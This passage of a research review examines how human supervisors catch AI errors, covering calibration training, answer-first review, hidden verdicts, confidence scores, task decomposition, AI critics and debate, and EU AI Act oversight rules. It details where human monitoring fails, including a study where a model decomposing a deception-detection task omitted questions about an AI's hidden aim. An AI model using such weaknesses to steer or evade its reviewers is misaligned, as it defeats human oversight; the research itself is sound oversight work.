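- the chance that the finding is true × the gain from acting on it, and
- the chance that the finding is false × the loss from acting on it.

This also shows when a test isn't worth its cost. If the change were a new reminder on the reviewers' screens, and the worst outcome were $5,000 wasted on software, the second figure would be only $2,000. She should then skip the $10,000 test and try the reminder, provided she is right that at worst it would have no effect.

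Some psychologists want much more evidence before anyone applies their research. *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* (IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic, proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", modelled on NASA's scale for new technology. A systematic review gets a finding no higher than level 3. The finding then needs a pilot (level 6) and tests in low-stakes and higher-stakes settings (levels 7 and 8) before use in a crisis. On that scale, even with the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, an employer would still have several levels to complete.

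Białek, Kowal and a colleague, in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, reply that a rocket doesn't have to be launched, but a government in a pandemic has to act. Using behavioural findings should therefore be compared with what the government would do otherwise, which is often to follow somebody's intuition. They add that interventions based on weak findings will mostly have no effect rather than cause harm, because in one set of 194 psychology replications, significant results in the original direction outnumbered reversals by 25 to 1.

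The first argument applies well to AI oversight. A company already using an AI system has some way of checking it, and keeping that method until researchers agree is also a decision. In the example above, each year of waiting gives up an expected $30,000 that a test could have secured. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made the same point in a 1965 lecture quoted by Rosner (2015). He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this doesn't free us to ignore what we know or put off the action it seems to require.

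The second argument is weaker. In Tyner and colleagues' more recent project, about 49% of papers replicated in the original direction and about 10% produced a significant result in the opposite direction, a ratio of only about 5 to 1. An intervention that has no effect can also do harm if a company relies on it and removes another safeguard, as the manager in the example would by cutting second looks.

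Early advice from behavioural scientists held up fairly well in one case. Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, reviewed 19 recommendations that researchers had published in April 2020. They found evidence on 18, and it supported 16. Some of the researchers behind the recommendations also helped write the assessment, though two independent teams judged the evidence. Many of the recommendations were also cautious. The claim that messages from trusted sources "can be effective", for instance, is much easier to confirm than a prediction of how many errors a training course will prevent.

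## Does calibration training help supervisors?

Calibration training teaches people to state probabilities that match how often they are right. It usually works on the task people practise, and sometimes on similar ones. But in the few experiments with AI, teaching people to judge their own accuracy hasn't clearly reduced the share of AI errors they accept. Teaching them what an AI system's confidence scores mean looks more promising.

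### Practice, feedback and a chart

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a commercial course that takes three to four hours and includes most of the usual elements of calibration training. Trainees judge whether statements like "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" are true, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. They also give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a certain number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test they get the right answers (*outcome feedback*) and a comparison of the score their confidence implied with their actual score (*performance feedback*).

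Performance feedback often includes a personal chart, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's results lie on the diagonal. If a reviewer was right on only 70% of the answers she was 90% sure of, her result for those answers lies 20 percentage points below the diagonal. She then knows to say 70% the next time she feels that sure.

The course also teaches two exercises. In the *equivalent bet*, a trainee imagines two ways to win $1,000. She wins the first if her answer is right, and the second if a wheel stops on a winning section whose size equals her stated confidence. If she has said 90% but would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% confident and should lower the number until she has no preference. In a *premortem*, she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her confidence.

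Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had some success with a similar exercise, in which people listed reasons against their own answers. Later evidence is mixed. Kelly and Mandel note that some related techniques, such as encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have little support.

### Does the improvement last and carry over?

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes two classic experiments. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three sessions and produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities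 well on some tasks before training.

Such fast learning suggests that people were mostly learning how to use the numbers. Koriat and colleagues proposed that poor calibration may come mainly from errors in translating a feeling of certainty into a probability, which training could correct. But if a reviewer replaces every 90% with 75% and every 80% with 65%, her calibration may improve a lot while her discrimination stays the same, because she still ranks the outputs in the same order from most to least certain.

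In a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested some of these people three to twelve months after their training. They compared the trained group with untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who had studied overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants.

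| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

(Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.)

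The trained group was still better calibrated than the untrained one. Its members claimed certainty for 9.6% of answers, compared with 22.4% in the untrained group, and were right on 96% of those answers, compared with 85%. The researchers had overcorrected and become underconfident.

The last row of the table is less encouraging. To calculate it, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half and a hard half:

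sensitivity to difficulty = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

Participants' accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions, but with a sensitivity of 0.30, a person's confidence would rise by only about 7 points. The trained group's sensitivity was no better than the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warned that the trained group may just have been lucky. They got about two thirds of the questions right both at the end of their training and in this test, so the confidence they had learned happened to suit the test. A supervisor with the same training might be well calibrated until an update made the AI's errors harder to spot, and then become overconfident again.

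The Good Judgment Project tested training on a much larger scale. Its volunteers forecast geopolitical events in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, and some of them took a course in probability judgement that lasted less than an hour. The course improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2017 analysis by Don Moore and colleagues in which the training was associated with better calibration because it reduced overconfidence.

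This is good evidence that brief training can help people who make real judgements over a long period. But the course taught several forecasting techniques, so calibration practice may account for only part of the gain. The forecasters also eventually found out what happened, while supervisors often don't.

### Better calibrated, or just less confident?

Kelly and Mandel tested the commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who make uncertain judgements for a living. The analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before the course and again about two days after it.

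When the analysts had to give ranges, they were overconfident before the course and much less so afterwards. On true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Their average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to 1 point, but the final average is close to zero because the two opposite errors offset each other. Kelly and Mandel's figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by at least about 14 points on the ranges and underconfident by at least about 12 points on the true-or-false questions.

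Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging how confident to be. That would be unsurprising, since the course repeatedly tells trainees that most people are overconfident. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking the tests twice. The course would have looked very successful if the researchers had used only the range questions.

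Calibration courses built on general-knowledge questions train people to doubt their own answers, which will probably make a supervisor defer to the AI more. A general loss of confidence would help her if it made her doubt the AI instead.

Stone and Opel (2000) tested two kinds of feedback on people judging slides of artworks. Performance feedback improved their calibration but not their discrimination, whereas teaching them about the art improved their discrimination. This suggests that a supervisor who needs to recognise bad code should study bad code. However, Sharp and colleagues (1988) reported that performance feedback improved the "resolution" (another name for discrimination) of people's confidence. Kelly and Mandel list the same study as one where feedback failed to improve calibration.

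Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback on outcomes, a reasonable person should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. They suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

AI errors are often not independent. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has broken an AI system's handling of dates. She has to review 100 answers that depend on dates and can't check any of them, so she gives each a 90% chance of being right. Either all 100 are right, and she looks underconfident by 10 points, or all 100 are wrong, and she looks overconfident by 90. Her estimate may have been sensible in both cases, but she would learn the wrong lesson from a calibration chart based on those answers.

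### Three methods on the income task

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers. The 241 participants did the income task from the team's first experiment, but without AI help. After ten practice profiles, they judged another 20 using one of the methods or none.

| Method | What participants did | ECE compared with no method | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
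| Think the Opposite | Said what might favour the other answer, and the likeliest reason they were wrong, before stating their confidence | Lower | Higher than with any other method |
| Thinking in Bets | Staked up to ten coins on each answer before stating their confidence | No significant difference | No significant increase |
| Calibration Status Feedback | Judged 20 extra profiles first, with feedback after each one and a calibration chart at the end | Lower | No significant increase |

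All three methods made people more accurate, perhaps because they thought harder. This makes the result for expected calibration error (ECE) harder to interpret, because an overconfident group's ECE will fall if people get more answers right and stay just as confident. None of the methods significantly reduced the share of answers that were confident but wrong, or the share that were unsure but right. The feedback group had also seen the right answers to 20 extra profiles, so they had more chance to learn about incomes as well as about their own judgment.

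The bets had a design problem. A person who stakes b coins on an answer with probability p of being right can expect to gain

b × p − b × (1 − p) = b × (2p − 1)

With two possible answers, a participant is always at least 50% sure of the one she prefers. If she is more than 50% sure, she expects to gain most by staking all ten coins, whether she is 55% or 95% sure. The bets therefore didn't reward people for judging accurately how sure they should be. Ten coins were also worth only five cents.

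The untrained group's confidence was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the Think and Feedback groups rated theirs. If an employer asks supervisors whether they need calibration training, those who need it most may therefore say they don't.

Next, Ma and colleagues tested whether calibration helps people who work with AI. Of 117 new participants, 57 received the feedback training. Everyone then followed the same steps as in the first experiment, with an AI model that was right 75% of the time and always showed its confidence.

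The trained participants had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the untrained participants. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They also rejected less of the AI's correct advice, and their final answers were more accurate. But they accepted about as many of the AI's errors as the untrained participants did.

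Even the fall in under-reliance is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues counted a case as under-reliance whenever the AI was right and the participant's final answer was wrong. The trained participants were already more accurate before they saw the AI's advice, averaging 78%, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct. A stricter measure, limited to cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, showed no significant difference in how often the final answer was right.

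### Why a calibrated supervisor can miss more errors

A supervisor who compares her confidence with the AI's has a threshold for accepting its advice. Better calibration changes that threshold but doesn't necessarily help her recognize which advice is wrong.

Suppose a supervisor answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 60 right. An AI system answers the same questions, reports 75% confidence in every answer, and gets 75 right. Their errors are independent, so both are right on 45 questions, only the AI is right on 30, only the supervisor is right on 15, and both are wrong on 10. When they disagree, she goes with whoever is more confident. Before training, she is 80% sure of every answer, so she always keeps her own. Training corrects her confidence to 60%, and she then takes the AI's answer whenever they disagree.

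| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's confidence in her own answers | 80% | 60% |
| Final answers that are right | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Right AI answers she rejects | 30 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| AI errors she accepts | 10 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The training has made her perfectly calibrated and 15 points more accurate, but her miss rate has risen from 40% to 100%. This is an improvement if the only goal is accuracy, but it makes her useless if her job is to catch the AI's errors. Training would change an underconfident supervisor in the opposite direction, and she might start to catch errors she used to let through.

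Now suppose she also learns to tell which of her answers are reliable. She still gets 60 right on her own, but she knows that 20 of her answers are certainly right and the other 80 are coin flips. If she keeps those 20 and takes the AI's answers on the rest, she gets 80 right and accepts only 20 of the AI's 25 errors. Her calibration was already perfect, so this improvement comes entirely from better discrimination.

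Real people's confidence varies from question to question, so the effect of training won't be this extreme. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training may have made participants better at the task but also more willing to defer, with roughly offsetting effects on over-reliance. Ma and colleagues themselves suggest that the training didn't improve calibration enough, and that people accept bad advice for many reasons besides misplaced self-confidence.

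The group that received calibration training made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was correct, but more errors when the AI was confidently wrong or right but unsure. People who learn to follow the more confident party become more vulnerable to an AI that is confidently wrong.

### Telling people that they are overconfident

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task to study what happens when people learn they are overconfident. In their first study, 128 people judged 20 profiles and learned after each one whether they were right and whether their confidence had been appropriate. People counted as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five points of their accuracy. By this standard, 116 (90.6%) were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

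A five-point limit is strict with only 20 questions. Someone who always says 60% and has a 60% chance of being right on each profile would fall within it only about half the time. But chance would produce as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so it can't explain a split of 116 to 1. The choice of questions probably explains some of the imbalance. The AI model was right on about 84% of ordinary profiles but only 75% of the ones Cau and Spano chose, so the participants faced an unusually hard set.

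In the second study, 159 people got the same feedback, then saw a calibration chart and a label telling them whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After this, 53 of them judged 20 new profiles alone. Their accuracy was 62.3% during the feedback and 60.4% afterwards, and their average ECE stayed at 0.19. Cau and Spano classed 42 of the 53 as overconfident the first time and 44 the second.

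Cau and Spano's result seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that similar feedback reduced expected calibration error (ECE). This may be because Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who hadn't, while Cau and Spano compared the same people during and after the feedback. If most of the learning happens quickly, as it did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, some of it would already have raised the scores in the first 20 questions. Even so, more than four fifths of Cau and Spano's participants remained overconfident after a chart and a label had shown most of them that they were.

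Another 53 participants judged the new profiles with an AI adviser after giving their own answers. Their ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.09 and their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.3%. This was the most successful group in the study by ECE alone, but the 49 members who had been overconfident agreed with the AI's answer 88% of the time, and their final answers were wrong on 86% of the questions it got wrong. Their calibration scores improved because they were mostly copying an AI whose confidence was well calibrated. Judging supervisors by ECE would therefore have favored a group that missed most of the AI's errors.

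Open-mindedness didn't help participants catch the AI's errors either. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about considering evidence that contradicts their beliefs agreed with the AI more often and rejected less of its correct advice. They also tended to accept more of its errors, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Learning what the AI's confidence means

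The calibration training in these experiments was about people's own answers. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct an AI system's misleading confidence instead. The study showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out if they were correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

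The AI was right half the time. Each of four groups of participants saw an AI whose confidence was reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed, so that it was more often right when it sounded unsure. Over 50 rounds, people with the overconfident AI improved from 55% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and their miss rate fell from 62% to 19%. By the end they accepted 92% of its right answers, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

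To describe how people learned, Li and Steyvers used the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how much attention the person pays to changes in its confidence. After each round the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the surprise, so a confident error by the AI causes a large change. In the group with the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI reported 50% confidence, the typical participant therefore went from thinking that it had a 65% chance of being right to thinking that it had a 13% chance.

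Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, average accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to get above 60% in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People seem to adjust fairly easily to an AI system that exaggerates, but many can't get used to one that is most reliable when it sounds least sure.

Unlike the self-confidence training, this practice clearly reduced misses without raising false alarms. But the experiment made the AI's confidence far more informative than it usually is. Someone who used it perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, a sensitivity (d′) of about 4. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues studied in 2024 had internal probabilities with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, or a d′ of about 1. If half of a model's answers were wrong, someone who used those probabilities perfectly would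 still judge only about 70% of the answers correctly.

Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session with immediate feedback. They didn't test whether the learning lasts or carries over to another AI system. Participants also couldn't check answers themselves. A supervisor who can check might do better, but she might also stop checking once she thinks she knows which scores to trust.

### What Article 14 asks for

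Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these requirements would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

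The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness alone will help much. Cau and Spano's participants learned that they were overconfident and remained so. They learned about overconfidence in their own answers rather than over-reliance on a machine, so the study doesn't directly test Article 14. Skitka's warnings to students, a closer test, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

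Beyond awareness, Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override it. Training like Li and Steyvers's fits the interpretation requirement well. A provider could give supervisors 50 practice cases from the system they will oversee, with its confidence scores and the right answers. This would help only if the scores separated right outputs from wrong ones, and supervisors would need new practice cases after any update that changed what a score of 80% means.

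## Which review procedures help one person catch more errors?

Unlike calibration training, which tries to change the supervisor, a review procedure changes when she sees each AI answer, what appears next to it, and what she has to do before approving it. Several procedures help people use AI advice better on average, but fewer reduce the share of AI errors that people accept. The best-known one didn't reduce that share in a recent trial with physicians.

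### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A person who sees the AI's answer first may never work out her own. If she has to commit to an answer beforehand, she can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Requiring her to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, making people think at the moment of decision. Doctors already used such techniques, such as pausing before a diagnosis or explicitly ruling out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

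In one experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it chose the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, or they had to either click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

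When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. People with no AI did best on these questions. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient barely changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. People did better on the AI's errors with forcing, but the averages imply that they also rejected more of its right answers, about 33% compared with 28% without. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, and their criterion moved towards rejecting. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing helped people tell the AI's right answers from its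 wrong ones, as well as making them more suspicious.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses the procedure reviewers prefer may therefore choose a bad one.

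### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised trial of answering first. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

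The researchers then made the system worse without telling anyone. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed images from different recordings, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could change both after seeing the recommendation. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that participants who answered first would be better at overriding wrong recommendations.

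Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer there was a missed error. People who answered before seeing the recommendation missed 48% of the AI's errors, and people who saw the recommendation first missed 35%.

Answering first may not have caused more misses, since the apparent harm in the last of the four blocks could be chance. The groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the blocks, but the 12.5-point difference in the last one has a standard error of about 7 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better for answering first, so a large benefit in that block is unlikely.

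Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output gave first answers that stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but they became less confident in them. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they had often recorded the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. If so, participants' having too little confidence in their own answers relative to the AI contributed to the misses.

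Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the declining reliability when describing the experiment afterwards. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

In the first block, the opposite problem lowered their accuracy more. The AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, but the participants averaged only 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error. Accepting every recommendation would have given them a higher score in that block but a very low one in the last.

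The trial has limits. Few AI systems drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched images appeared only in the last one, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the wrong recommendations. Participants also had no patient to examine and little other clinical information.

Answering first may have helped in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound trial because people could otherwise accept a suggestion about a meal without studying the photograph. Both groups in the heart-sound trial had to listen to the recording, so answering first may not have made people examine the evidence much more. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the meal experiment's improvement comes from three designs combined.

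Ma and colleagues' Think the Opposite exercise is also a form of cognitive forcing, but they didn't test it with AI advice.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

If people tend to stop thinking when they see the AI's verdict, a simple remedy is to leave the verdict out. The AI can still do the tedious work of finding relevant information, and the reviewer can decide what it means.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on the real supervision task of checking whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. They built an AI assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unaided online raters.

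The assistant's confidence did help predict its accuracy, though. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided raters did better. Separate groups of raters then judged these difficult sentences, with each group shown different parts of the assistant's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
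|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Showing everything improved accuracy most when the assistant was right and reduced it most when the assistant was wrong. Only search results with quotations improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference in either case, so the choice of quotations seems to have mattered.

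Quotations raised raters' overall accuracy on these sentences by about 4 or 6 points, depending on which unaided figure is right. Accuracy was 73.3% with quotations. Jain and colleagues report 69.3% without them, but the two figures in the table imply about 67%.

The gain also came mainly from fewer false alarms. Raters who saw quotations but not the assistant's verdicts gave ratings that disagreed with 21% of its right verdicts, down from 29%. When the assistant was wrong, they made the same error 36% of the time, compared with 38.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Hiding the verdict therefore avoided the extra misses that showing it caused, but it didn't make people better than unaided raters at catching the assistant's errors.

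Even this benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool had improved their unaided accuracy on all sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A company that tests a procedure on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

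Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide sentences when its confidence was above 62% and gave the rest to people. Together they were 89.3% accurate across all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and 91.3% accurate when the people had quotations. Both combined results used the most common answer from several raters, and the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. A single reviewer would probably do less well on new material.

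### Showing how confident the AI is

Reviewers could use a confidence score to decide where to concentrate. In Ma and colleagues' income task, showing a score reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. People may also follow an inaccurate score as readily as an accurate one.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right.

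On eight puzzles, right suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On another seven puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five suggestions were labelled medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but with ordinary calibrated scores some high-confidence answers can still be wrong, and on these eight puzzles every high-confidence answer was correct. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what perfect error warnings would achieve than to what a company could expect from a well-calibrated model.

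The experiment shows more clearly how strongly people respond to an AI that sounds sure. When participants had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they abandoned their answer roughly one time in three if the AI expressed high confidence (odds of 0.46) and one time in eight if it expressed low confidence (odds of 0.14). The confidence labels also affected false alarms. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they were about six times as likely to end up wrong as right if the AI sounded unsure, but only about half as likely if it sounded sure.

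Over the whole session, the labels were almost uninformative, since they were right on eight puzzles and reversed on seven. People followed them anyway, and rated confident advice as more useful. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and different puzzles came with different labels, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may come from the puzzles themselves.

Before showing reviewers a confidence score, a company should check on its own cases that the score is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. It is better not to show a score that fails this test. If the score passes, the kind of practice Li and Steyvers used could teach reviewers how much to discount it.

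### Offering two answers or splitting up the task

Showing a reviewer two possible answers could remind her that the AI might be wrong and give her a specific alternative to consider. Splitting a question into parts could let her concentrate on the parts where the AI is unsure. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, however, raters who saw three candidate answers or got help with subtasks did worse than unaided raters on the items the models got wrong.

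Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took questions from several datasets, including ones on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. They collected assisted answers only on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, and reported results for 122 of those questions.

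Unaided people answered 28.4% of these questions correctly. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised this to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the people using it outscored it by less than one question in 122.

When the model's main answer was right, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance. About two thirds of the overall gain came from people accepting the model's right answers. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. However, although people gained little when the model was wrong, their accuracy didn't fall, so the result doesn't show that the advice misled them overall.

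Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was right. Presenting the two in random order might reduce this, though Shi and colleagues' raters still picked wrong candidates even with random ordering. The suggestions helped most when they saved people work, for instance by giving them a specific idea to check against a long text.

The model divided each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answered them, and sent those on which its confidence was below 80% to a person. It then combined the answers. This procedure raised people's accuracy by 10 points on a fact-finding dataset and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it lowered accuracy by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and scored 0% on all three deception datasets.

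The model's choice of questions plausibly explains the deception result. When asked to break down a conversation in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden aim, the model produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could have answered them all correctly without ever considering that possibility. When the AI under review, or a similar one, divides up the work, its questions also determine what the reviewer considers.

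These figures come from small samples. For most datasets, the researchers used only the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident. That was about ten questions for each deception dataset, before they set some aside. The participants were also lay people answering questions that would challenge specialists.

### AI critics and debates

An AI critic reads another system's output and lists possible faults for a person to check. This should help because checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the fault unaided. OpenAI introduced a prominent example, CriticGPT, in 2024 to find errors in code. It did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it couldn't outperform the critic alone.

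A critic that reports more faults will probably find more real ones, but may also invent more. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that oversight experiments have largely scored whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real error. In most studies, a reviewer who rejected bad work for an invented reason would therefore be scored as correct. The paper's datasets include arguments that are right that a computer program is faulty but wrong about which part. A programmer who believed such an argument would get credit for catching the error but would then try to fix the wrong part of the program.

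In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, which would let a person judge between systems that know more than she does. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that researchers assign it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to three turns of 100 words on each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3%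 before and 48.8% after).

The improvement looks smaller when compared with random guessing. The researchers gave about half of the judges a false belief about the topic at the start, and judges who ignored the debate and guessed would have raised their score from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final score a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Debate seems to have weakened people's false beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable judges.

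Earlier results with human judges are mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84% accuracy after debates between people and 74% after human consultancy. When AI systems of the time argued instead, judges reached 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy, partly because those systems argued poorly for wrong answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptical judges, accuracy rose with both procedures, and the difference between debate and consultancy wasn't significant.

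None of these comparisons tested a procedure against simply trusting the model's answer. In the usual form of consultancy, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always believed it would score 50%. The systems people supervise at work are usually right far more often. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped people mainly when the model was wrong. They argue that researchers should test whether a procedure beats simply deferring to the model.

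A procedure could fail that test and still be useful for catching errors. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and, after a debate, judges pick the right side 80% of the time, whether or not the model was right. They would be more accurate if they accepted every answer, which would give 90%. But they catch 80 of the 100 errors, while wrongly rejecting 180 correct answers. To show this trade-off, researchers would have to report judges' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

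In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, one group of raters saw two versions of the assistant's output, one arguing that the sentence they were checking was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters did no better than unaided ones, whether the assistant's own verdict was right or wrong. Many may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other form of help. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

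### Checklists, time and cost

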